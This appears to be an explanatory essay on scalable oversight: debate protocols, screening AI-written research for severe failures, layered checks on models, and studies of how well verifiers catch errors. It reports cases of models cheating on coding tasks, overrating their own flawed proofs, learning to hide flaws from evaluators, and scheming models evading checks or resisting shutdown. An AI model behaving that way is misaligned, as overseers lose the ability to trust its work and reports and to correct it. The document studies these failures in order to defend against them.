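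AI assistance helps only partly with the problem of volume. AI systems can produce research much faster than people can review it, so there are more errors in total and less time to look for each. An assistant can point a reviewer to the most suspicious parts, but every false alarm also takes time. Much of the difficulty in practice has come from volume. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late-2025 post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes model assistance as useful for long transcripts because the models were "doing a lot of stuff". At that time, people could still understand what the models did by reviewing it directly.

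The pressure to win approval is harder to deal with. It leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss, and an assistant changes which errors those are. If an engineer with an assistant catches every flaw she can confirm, training against her verdicts removes those flaws and leaves the ones she can't confirm. She would then confirm a smaller share of the remaining flaws, even if she and her assistant were as good as before.

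Some AI-generated work may also rest on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from vast amounts of data. An accurate critique of such an argument could be just as hard to follow. In that case, the assistant can find and state the flaw without helping the engineer confirm it.

People may also accept a critique for reasons unrelated to whether it's right. Barnes and Christiano note that in free-form debates between people, a dishonest debater can use ambiguity, draw attention away from the weak parts of her argument or deliberately misinterpret her opponent. If an AI system defended invalid critiques in these ways, the engineer might accept more of them, which would raise $b$ in the formula above.

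### Smaller claims and a second critic

Defenders of assisted evaluation reply that assistance can widen the range of flaws people can check, because a flaw that is too hard to check as a whole may depend on a fact that is easy to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example from code review. A reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The model that wrote the code defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, which calls a library of ready-made code. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can settle that by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

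Splitting a critique in this way helps people confirm more of the flaws that depend on a narrow fact, but it helps less with fuzzy questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts may disagree about these too. The method is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often that is true in alignment research. The method also requires someone to know which part to examine, so it fails against an obfuscated argument.

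The ceiling also depends on the engineer's ability to reject invalid critiques, and a second model can help with that by attacking the critique. Suppose half the critiques are valid and she accepts 90% of all critiques, valid or not. If rebuttals lead her to accept only 30% of the invalid ones, while she still accepts 90% of the valid ones, the chance that a critique she accepts is valid rises from 50% to 75%. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to stop debaters from later changing what they meant. They keep a copy of the debater from the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy, which has no access to the later debate. A rebuttal can't help if both models miss the same error, or if neither can find the faulty step.

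It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the attack itself. In a follow-up on experiments with critics and rebuttals, Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, found that extra critiques helped mainly because averaging over them gave a steadier score. Searching for the strongest critique added little, except on a set of programming problems when the models also wrote rebuttals.

Developers could avoid obfuscation by making the policy write out the whole argument in a form people can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier debate protocol from 2024 that does this. For the database change, the policy would have to write documentation that answers every plausible objection to every piece of the code. This protects the honest critic, but it gives up the advantage of examining only the small part of the argument in dispute.

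### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a newer protocol to keep that advantage without requiring the critic to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes a claim and defends it. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. It works as follows:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether earlier subclaims are true.
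3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the models repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

In each round, a judge compares the estimator's new probabilities with the probability it gave earlier for the claim they support. If they don't match, the prover gains points if it predicted the direction of the error correctly and loses points if it didn't. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The estimator's score is always the negative of the prover's.

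The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round so that an honest prover can recover from earlier losses. With a factor of 10, the first four rounds might be worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points. An estimator that starts with a false probability must either keep giving false ones until the person's verdict exposes it, or give one that is inconsistent with its earlier answers. In either case, the honest prover can then win more points than it has lost so far.

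Now suppose that the prover is dishonest. It claims that the database change is safe and offers 20 subclaims, one of which is false, though neither model can tell which. In ordinary debate, the critic has to pick one and will probably pick a true one. In the new protocol, the estimator can give each subclaim a 95% chance of being true, and the prover has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. Say it picks a subclaim at random and bets that the estimate is too low, with a payoff equal to the size of the error. It gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, so its average gain is

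$$0.95 \times 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever the prover's strategy, some estimator with comparable computing power can choose probabilities that, on average, the prover can't tell from the truth, so the prover gets almost no reward for dishonesty. But an honest prover with the right kind of argument can guarantee itself a reward. Training should therefore favour honest answers if it reaches an equilibrium where the prover does as well as it can against the estimator's best response.

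The right kind of argument is one that is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims make only a small difference to the conclusion. Let $P$ be the probability of the conclusion under one set of probabilities, and $P'$ its probability when each of these changes by less than $\epsilon$. The argument is stable if, for some fixed $\rho$ below 1,

$$|P-P'| < \rho\epsilon.$$

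A chain of 20 steps that must all be right fails this test. Lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers that of the conclusion by 18 points, to 82%. An estimator could use this to cast serious doubt on a true conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each step. An argument from five independent pieces of evidence, any three of which are enough, is less sensitive to such errors. If each piece is 90% likely to hold, the conclusion is 99.1% likely, and lowering each to 89% lowers the conclusion by only about a quarter of a point.

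The database change has to survive a power failure at any moment, and arguing that it does tends to take a long chain of steps. To make a stable case, the prover would need separate kinds of evidence, such as many tests that together make the change likely to be safe even if no single test is convincing. If it can't find enough, the estimator can win by giving low probabilities, and the engineer loses a change that may have been good. Instability doesn't help a dishonest prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they require stability for usefulness and not for safety. But if developers make an argument stable by taking a vote over many pieces of evidence, safety does depend on those pieces being independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

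Obfuscated arguments can succeed when a flaw must be located before it counts against the work, and the protocol removes that requirement. Barnes praised the proof but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscation is a problem. An evaluator could already stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the hard part was recognising the honest arguments among them, and she doesn't think the protocol solves her original examples. She also noted that models may know things that no argument people can understand would establish, so even a protocol that could tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones wouldn't fully solve the problem of latent knowledge.

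The estimator's task may also require more computation than "comparable computing power" suggests. For $q$ subclaims, the proof's bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{2q}$, which is about a million for ten subclaims. Training might find a more efficient strategy, but the proof doesn't guarantee one. The estimator must also have the prover's knowledge. Irving wrote in the comments that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against, and that the models should be similar, with the estimator given access to the prover's reasoning or context. This is again the same-model condition, which is harder to meet when the policy has had more training or time.

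A person still answers the last question in every debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what developers would have to establish before relying on debate, and it lists good human input as a requirement separate from stability. Another commenter asked what would happen if people consistently rated pleasant claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable. The prover could choose subclaims that exploit this bias, and the estimator would have to contradict either the human judge or itself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is "a big issue", but suggested that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of it. He was particularly worried that people like to believe new safety schemes will work, because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research.

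## The case for a smaller goal: catching severe failures

The engineer could settle for less than a full judgement of the database change. She may never know whether it is the best way to speed up the system, but if she can reliably reject changes that destroy data or open a back door, she can use the rest, even if some are mediocre. On this view, missing many flaws in superhuman work is acceptable as long as she catches every *severe failure*, meaning an output that is dangerous, deceptive or badly wrong.

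On a related view, evaluation has to work only until developers have a trustworthy AI that can do alignment research about as well as a human, which was the goal of OpenAI's 2023 plan. Some researchers combine this view with the smaller goal, and plan to catch severe failures until such an AI exists.

### Ranking good work

Suppose a policy writes 100 versions of the change and the engineer keeps the one she scores highest. Let true quality and her scores be jointly normal with correlation $r$. The highest of 100 scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and each standard deviation of score is worth $r$ standard deviations of quality, so

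$$\text{expected gain in quality} \approx 2.5\,r.$$

At $r=0.5$, the version she keeps is 1.25 standard deviations better than the average one. At $r=0.2$, it is only 0.5 better.

The correlation can fall as the policy improves, even if the engineer judges as well as before. Suppose her score is the true quality plus an error of fixed size. At $r=0.5$, the variance of the error is three times that of quality. If training then eliminates the poor versions and shrinks the standard deviation of quality to 35% of what it was, the same error lowers $r$ to 0.2. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. Because quality also varies less, picking the best of 100 now gains about a seventh as much quality as before. The correlation falls further if she can't follow the remaining differences.

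Academic peer review shows a similar pattern. In 2014, NeurIPS had two independent committees review 10% of its submissions. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees' quality scores had a correlation of 0.546. Scores had a correlation of 0.22 with later citations (on a logarithmic scale) among rejected papers, but only 0.051 among accepted papers, probably because their scores covered a narrower range. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, though, and even 0.22 is a weak correlation.

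A low correlation also affects what the policy learns from further training. Picking the highest score selects for everything that raises the score, including things unrelated to quality. In the example, the unrelated part of the score rises by $2.5\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of its own standard deviations, which is about 2.2 at $r=0.5$ and almost 2.5 at $r=0.2$. If that part is random noise, training on it mostly wastes effort. But if the engineer consistently overrates confident notes and tidy code, the policy will learn to produce them, and its scores can stop reflecting quality, as they did in the Atari experiment.

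### Screening out disasters

Suppose she has 1,000 changes to check, 10 of which contain a severe failure. Her checks catch 90% of severe failures and wrongly flag 5% of the other changes. She catches 9 failures, misses 1 and raises about 50 false alarms. Severe failures fall from 1% of all the changes to about 0.1% of those she accepts. She or a specialist has to examine the 59 flagged changes closely, about 15% of which contain a severe failure, but nobody has to rank the 940 or so that pass.

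Screening for severe failures can work where ranking fails, because a severe failure may differ from good work far more than good pieces of work differ from one another. A reviewer who can't say which of two sound papers is better may still recognise a paper with invented data. Some severe failures are less distinct, however. A code change that loses one payment in a million could be excellent in all other respects.

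If an evaluator has a 90% chance of catching each severe failure, and misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one out of 10 is 65%. Whether one miss is acceptable depends on whether people can undo the damage. A company that keeps backups and tries each change on a few customers first can survive a bad change, but it may not recover from one that gives control of its servers to an AI system that resists being shut out.

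She can be stricter, but she will then flag more good changes. Suppose her levels of suspicion for good and dangerous changes follow two normal curves of equal width. To catch 99% of the severe failures with the same checks, she would have to flag about 27% of the good changes, which is roughly 270 false alarms. To catch 99.9%, she would have to flag more than half of them.

Researchers disagree about how many failures the world can tolerate. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025, argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each mistake. He thinks this because new models need so much capital, and progress has been so smooth, that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. But in the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies would have to make AI systems millions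 of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated attempts usually correct mistakes in science. Physicists long believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. But developers who mistakenly believe an AI system is safe could deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake.

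The detection rate can also fall without anyone noticing. Suppose half of the 10 severe failures now look like ordinary work, and the engineer flags them no more often than good changes. She would catch about 5 of the 10 instead of 9. Her measured detection rate would still be 90% if she had tested it only on the old kind of failure. A policy that intends to deceive could disguise its failures like this, but training on her verdicts could have the same effect even if the policy had no such intent.

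### Several imperfect checks on the model itself

Sam Bowman applies the smaller goal to whole models in *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 Anthropic essay. He doubts that researchers will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given attempt at it will succeed, so he proposes that they concentrate on catching and fixing misaligned models.

Developers would run about half a dozen largely independent checks. Some would examine the model's internal workings, some would try to provoke bad behaviour, and others would monitor the model after release. If a check produced a warning sign, developers would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training, change the procedure and try again. Anthropic did something like this when partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, though its changes only partly solved the problem.

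Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. If each of six such checks catches half of all misaligned models, only 1 misaligned model in 64 gets past them all. But if 10% of misaligned models can evade every check for the same reason, at least 10% will get through however many checks there are. Bowman thinks evading every check would be very hard for a model that isn't substantially superhuman. The model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal features that researchers can read, and tell real opportunities from artificial tests, while people regularly spot-checked its work.

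Retraining until a model passes weakens the checks, because it also selects for models that can evade them. Suppose aligned models always pass and misaligned ones pass 1 time in 64. If each training run has a 20% chance of producing an aligned model, the first model to pass has a 6% chance of being misaligned. If each run has only a 1% chance, the first model to pass has a 61% chance of being misaligned. Bowman also notes that the danger depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with. He considers it plausible that developers with excellent versions of every check could safely repeat the process thousands of times, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of repeats might be enough for the checks to fail.

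The results can also be ambiguous, since no sharp line separates a model's mistakes from a deliberate pattern of bad behaviour. Checking even one model thoroughly takes a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm in 60 pages.

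Bowman limits his proposal to early systems at about the level of human experts. He expects alignment to get harder once models reason much better than people, and such models might evade the checks in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then developers will have AI systems that can do much of the safety research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected. But he said that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" when models are very superhuman.

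### Severe failures made of small choices

Screening works only if a severe failure contains something an evaluator could recognise as severe. In the database shortcut, that is the function that confirms payments too early. An AI-written study of whether the next model is safe might have no single flaw that serious. Suppose its author makes ten judgement calls, such as which test runs to exclude and which replies to count as ambiguous, and each lowers the estimated risk by 20%. Together they lower it by almost 90%, but a reviewer might find each choice defensible and approve the study.

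Pfau raised this problem in a reply to Leike's January essay, and also posted the reply under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. When a model writes new research code, it makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to report. These decisions run through all of the work, so reviewers can't isolate and check them. Pfau adds that human science corrects itself largely because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all be biased in the same direction.

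A safety assessment can go wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the papers reduce the chance of scheming from 50% to 0.1% if the theory is right and leave it at 50% if the theory is wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of scheming is about 5%, fifty times the 0.1% estimate. The severe failure is in how someone combined the papers, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time won't find it.

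One response is to rely on fewer, more decisive results. But someone has to choose them, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI system chooses them, people have to trust its judgement about which papers matter most. Another response is to use checks that don't depend on reading the research, such as Bowman's tests of the finished model. These tests could reveal a dangerous model even if the research behind it was misleading. They are less useful if the same researchers, or copies of the same AI system, based the tests on the same mistaken theory.

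### No guidance towards excellence

A verdict of "no severe failure" is also a poor measure of how good the work is. If 99 of 100 versions of the database change pass, training on the verdicts rewards all 99 equally. A policy could pass every time by changing nothing, which would be safe but useless. In alignment research, passing without doing useful work could also be dangerous if developers kept building stronger systems while their AI researchers produced harmless, mediocre papers.

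In a note to his essay, Bowman agrees that developers must be very good at getting excellent safety research out of their models. But he expects commercial pressure to produce most of the methods for doing so, because companies want excellent work in other fields too and the methods should carry over. He says safety research could need a major effort of its own if progress came to depend on separate investment in each field.

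In his answer, evaluators screen out severe failures, while some other signal, such as measured speed or expert approval, guides the policy towards better work. The two can conflict, as when a policy rewarded for speed drops a safety step, so the screen has to resist constant pressure from the other signal. It would face less pressure if developers used it only to decide which models to release, and never to train them, but retraining a model until it passes brings some of that pressure back.

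### A researcher whose work people can still read

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He says people will be able to understand this model's work because it will be at human level and in their own field. And if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, so can a model with the same research ability.

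Leike expects this researcher to emerge through a series of small improvements, so developers can adjust their safeguards as they go. He reports that in 2025 Claude took over writing almost all research code at Anthropic and reading most transcripts. Claude has passed the alignment team's research brainstorming interview since version 3.7. In an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

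These examples show that the models are useful, but not that anyone could trust one to choose a research direction. The term "human level" also covers large differences between skills. A model could match people at planning research while far exceeding them at mathematics, and its papers might then rest on proofs that its human colleagues couldn't follow. Even people who can understand each paper may not have time to read them all.

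The argument depends most on people being able to judge *research taste*, the sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing. Leike (2026) wrote on X in April that most alignment research "is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". In the January essay that reports his team's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks, he accepts that taste might become the bottleneck. He suggests that developers could train models on examples of good taste, or let them try many ideas, including unpromising ones, and filter the findings afterwards. They could also have models replicate the most interesting results many times.

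Each of these solves only part of the problem. People still need taste to pick the training examples and filter the findings. Replication exposes results due to chance, but if a test of honesty actually measures politeness, repeating it will give the same misleading result.

Leike also replies that automation would help a great deal even if people had to supply all the taste, because decisions that need it take up only a small part of their time. If these decisions took 5% of a researcher's time, automating everything else would let her complete up to 20 times as many projects. She would then spend all her time on these decisions, and further improvements in the model's coding wouldn't speed her up. The model would still fall short of an AI researcher that can take over from people.

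### Which research people can evaluate

How far people can judge an AI researcher depends on the kind of research it does. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by the tools available for evaluating it:

- In "number go up" research, success means improving a measured quantity. Examples include reducing how often a model flatters its users or cheats on tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI researchers scores of this kind to improve.
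- In normal science, people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. They can test an interpretation by checking its further predictions or its mathematics.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much. People can only think about an argument and debate it, as they do in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future.

Carlsmith is optimistic about the first two, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science and companies have strong reasons to automate fields such as biology. He is more worried about conceptual research, which in alignment includes identifying new threats and judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. He cites Yudkowsky's remark that people have argued for ten years over whether to believe Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano. People still can't tell which of them is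 right, even though both are honest human beings.

Like Leike, Carlsmith aims for an AI system that can safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since the superintelligence could do that research too. He also thinks people could probably build one without major conceptual advances that no experiment can test. AI systems would first automate experimental work, which people can evaluate fairly well. These systems could then run large numbers of experiments on oversight methods, how models behave in unfamiliar situations and how to interpret their internal workings. The results would help people decide when to trust AI systems on conceptual questions.

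This relies on judging a system as well as its work. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and how they checked it. Similarly, people could predict how an AI researcher will behave on questions they can't check by studying how it behaves on questions they can. Carlsmith notes that a scheming model could spoil this evidence by behaving well only where people can check. Even without scheming, someone has to combine the evidence into a verdict, and he accepts that this is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues think this step is especially hard to supervise.

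One reader objected in the comments that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. The reader's example was two experiments on how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal, which found times of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating them would confirm both numbers, so repetition wouldn't explain the difference. The reader's explanation was that one experiment didn't measure reabsorption, and somebody had to think of that possibility before anyone could test it. Carlsmith replied that his categories concern how people evaluate an idea, not how they come up with it. Once an AI system suggests the explanation, people can design an experiment to check it.

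The reader answered that this works only when the system suggests something. A person can usually confirm a report that a paper is missing an important idea, but not a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought this problem was no worse than in other fields. A company that asks a model for a more efficient AI architecture can test each suggestion, but it can't tell what better designs the model failed to propose.

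The comparison works for research that aims to find improvements, because missing one only leaves things as they were. It doesn't work for screening, where the engineer accepts a change because her assistant found nothing seriously wrong with it. Planting failures can show how often the assistant misses planted ones, but as Leike pointed out, real failures may look different.

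## Do models find flaws as fast as they learn to avoid or hide them?

An assistant built from the same model as the policy keeps up only if it gets better at finding flaws at least as fast as the flaws left in the policy's work get harder to find. Researchers have compared these two trends for summaries, mathematics, factual knowledge and code.

### The first measurements, from 2022

Saunders and colleagues made the first direct comparison, with five models of increasing ability. The models were pretrained on different data, so the researchers ranked them by prediction error after fine-tuning instead of by size. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text, such as the setting of a story, usually in two to ten sentences.

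The share of summaries in which labellers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. The flaws that remained in the stronger models' summaries were also harder to criticise. But the models' ability to criticise their own summaries grew faster than their ability to write summaries that were hard to criticise.

The figures for flawless summaries depend on what the labellers noticed. In a separate experiment with longer texts, labellers working alone criticised 54% of the best model's summaries, while those who saw the model's critiques criticised 78%. Few of the extra criticisms seem to have been mistakes. When summaries contained a deliberate flaw, their writers judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labellers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted labellers. So some of the summaries that looked flawless probably had flaws the labellers missed.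 The training data also included more critiques of the stronger models' summaries, although the researchers thought this made little difference.

Four synthetic tasks did not depend on human oversight, because a program could check every answer and critique. The models had to add two six-digit numbers, solve 3-SAT formulas, put words in alphabetical order, and answer pairs of reading questions from the RACE dataset. A critique had to name a specific mistake, such as a wrong digit or two neighbouring words in the wrong order. The results mostly showed the same favourable trend as those for summaries, but less clearly, which is partly why Saunders and colleagues doubted that the trend was fundamental.

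### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't explain

To measure how much a model detects without stating it, Saunders and colleagues compared three scores:

- The generator score, $G$, is the average quality of a single answer.
- For the discriminator score, $D$, the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates less likely to contain a flaw. $D$ is the average quality of the answers it keeps.
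- For the critique score, $C$, the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how serious each criticism is, if it's valid, and the answer with the less serious one wins. $C$ is the average quality of the winners.

The differences between these scores are the *generator, discriminator and critique gaps*. With invented figures, if single answers are right 60% of the time, discrimination raises this to 72% and critiques raise it to 67%, then

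$$D-G=12,\qquad C-G=7,\qquad D-C=5 \text{ points}.$$

The last gap matters most to an evaluator. If it's positive, picking answers by the model's own ratings gives better results than having a person pick them with the help of its critiques, so some of what the model detects isn't reaching the evaluator.

For summaries, this gap was positive. Larger models did better at both tasks, but the gap stayed about the same, with no clear sign that critique was catching up. The gap was also positive for 3-SAT, but negative for addition and the reading questions. It may have shrunk with model size on most of the synthetic tasks, but the reading questions showed the opposite trend.

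These gaps are an inexact measure of the flaws a model detects but doesn't report. A model might rate a summary poorly because its style suggests a careless labeller wrote it, which would widen the gap even though the model hadn't detected any particular flaw. Critiques have their own advantage, because a model can suggest a flaw it isn't sure about and let the person decide.

### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

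For a larger comparison in *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 4,444 questions with known answers, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in everyday language. Each model answered the questions, then judged answers from all 15 models without seeing the correct answers.

Wrong answers from stronger models were much harder to detect. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reason consistently from there.

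At these detection rates, 32% of the weaker model's mistakes go undetected, compared with 83% of the stronger model's. The stronger model would have to make fewer than 39% as many mistakes as the weaker model to have fewer undetected mistakes.

Part of the drop may be because Alibaba made both the verifier and the stronger model, and related models may share mistakes. But nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, including those from other companies.

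The drop shows what happens when the policy improves and the verifier doesn't. In the same-model argument, both improve together, so the effect of a stronger verifier also matters. On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's accuracy rose steadily with its ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65% (guessing would give 50%), and on hard questions in the other two areas it hardly improved. When the policy was strong, using GPT-4o instead of a much smaller verifier to filter its answers made little difference. With either verifier, filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points.

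One reason is that the verifiers often checked an answer by solving the problem themselves, which made checking about as hard as answering. When they rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of their explanations contained a mistake in their own solution.

Zhou and colleagues used general-purpose models without training them as verifiers, and even the best of these models are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The main pattern still held when the team tried reasoning models and the larger Qwen3-235B.

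### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

With factual knowledge, the advantage of checking depends on how well a model has learned the fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. After each pass through the training data, they tested whether the models could supply the right answer and whether the models could tell it from a wrong one.

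The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could recall it. With more training, recall usually caught up, though one small model kept a gap throughout. So a model is most useful for checking its own facts when it has only partly learned them. Once it has learned them well, the gap matters less because the model makes fewer mistakes.

When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, but recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. The checker can therefore still catch some mistakes about facts that the model no longer recalls reliably.

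Changing a fact had a less helpful result. When the researchers replaced the original answer throughout the training data, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. A reviewer with this weakness might approve a database change that relies on an outdated manual, even if the reviewer would give the current rule when asked.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in commercial systems by asking models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families about stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the answer for little-documented events. They could recognise it for events with more coverage, and could also recall it for events with still more. But recalling a basketball score involves little reasoning, so the result may not apply to finding a fault in a long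 proof or program.

### Retraining the verifier as the prover improves

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to stop a verifier from falling behind while another model trained on its verdicts. In their work on mathematical proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and give it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs. If $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ the verifier's, the verifier's reward for accuracy was

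$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|.$$

This left a loophole, since a verifier could give a bad proof the right score but invent the reason. The team added *meta-verification*, a second check on whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Once this check was part of the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. The model that did the second check also produced these quality ratings, so they aren't independent evidence.

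DeepSeek then trained a prover to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. As the prover improved, the verifier could miss its errors on a single reading, so the team had the verifier read each new proof many times and used meta-verification to discard mistaken objections. If enough objections survived, the proof received the lowest score the verifier had given it. If none did, the team labelled the proof correct. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts, then trained the next verifier on the resulting labels. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling completely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

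Repeated reading helps with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If it has a 5% chance of detecting an error on each reading, and the readings are independent, it has about a 96% chance of detecting that error at least once in 64 readings. But if it can't detect the error at all, more readings won't help. The procedure would then label the proof correct, and training on that label would train the next verifier to accept the same error.

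At first, when the prover had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek had started the prover from a copy of the verifier, so having the same knowledge wasn't enough to make it assess its own proofs honestly. To correct this, DeepSeek based 24% of the prover's main reward on the accuracy of its self-assessment.

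The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts checked the proofs the model had rated highest. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and the model usually found real flaws in its proofs of the others.

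So the verifier stayed accurate enough to guide training up to a high level. But the competitions contain few problems, and the paper's main results don't show how often the verifier missed errors in each round. Several other comparisons use the final verifier as the judge, so they can't reveal errors it consistently overlooks.

### One model that writes and reviews code

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and review it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that can search the whole codebase and run programs. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Authors edit the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes.

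Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on code written by people and by Codex. But these percentages only measure how often people act on its comments, so they don't account for subtle flaws it misses. The seven-point difference could also arise because people and Codex tend to work on different kinds of changes.

A second test used serious bugs that an earlier reviewer had reported and the code's authors had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of them using only a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code, which supports the view that checking work can take less computation than doing it. However, the reviewer found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance fell more on Codex's code when it had less computation. The test also left out any bug that the earlier reviewer had missed, so it couldn't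 show whether Codex was producing flaws that such reviewers don't notice.

Some of the misses are deliberate, because OpenAI designed the reviewer to report fewer problems so that false alarms wouldn't lead developers to ignore it. The automated checks OpenAI uses to train code-writing models are instead meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if some alarms are false. So the reviewer's record in use doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained directly on its verdicts. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but acknowledge there is "no clean direct measurement" of this.

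### Mistakes that the policy and the critic share

A critic can be very accurate in general and still miss most of a policy's mistakes if it makes the same ones. To measure how far two models share mistakes, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard comparison of observed and expected agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{expected}}}{1-c_{\text{expected}}}.$$

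Here $c_{\text{observed}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{expected}}$ is what that share would be if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are each 90% accurate, $c_{\text{expected}}$ is 82%. If $c_{\text{observed}}$ is 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5, and the second model is wrong on 55% of the questions that the first gets wrong, instead of the 10% expected by chance. As a critic on yes-or-no questions, the second model would miss more than half of the first model's mistakes despite its 90% accuracy.

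Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for the models' confidence and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among more capable models. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. This weakens the case for using another company's model as the critic.

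They also found that models judge models similar to themselves too generously. Nine judge models marked written answers from other models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across all nine judges, similarity was still associated with higher marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

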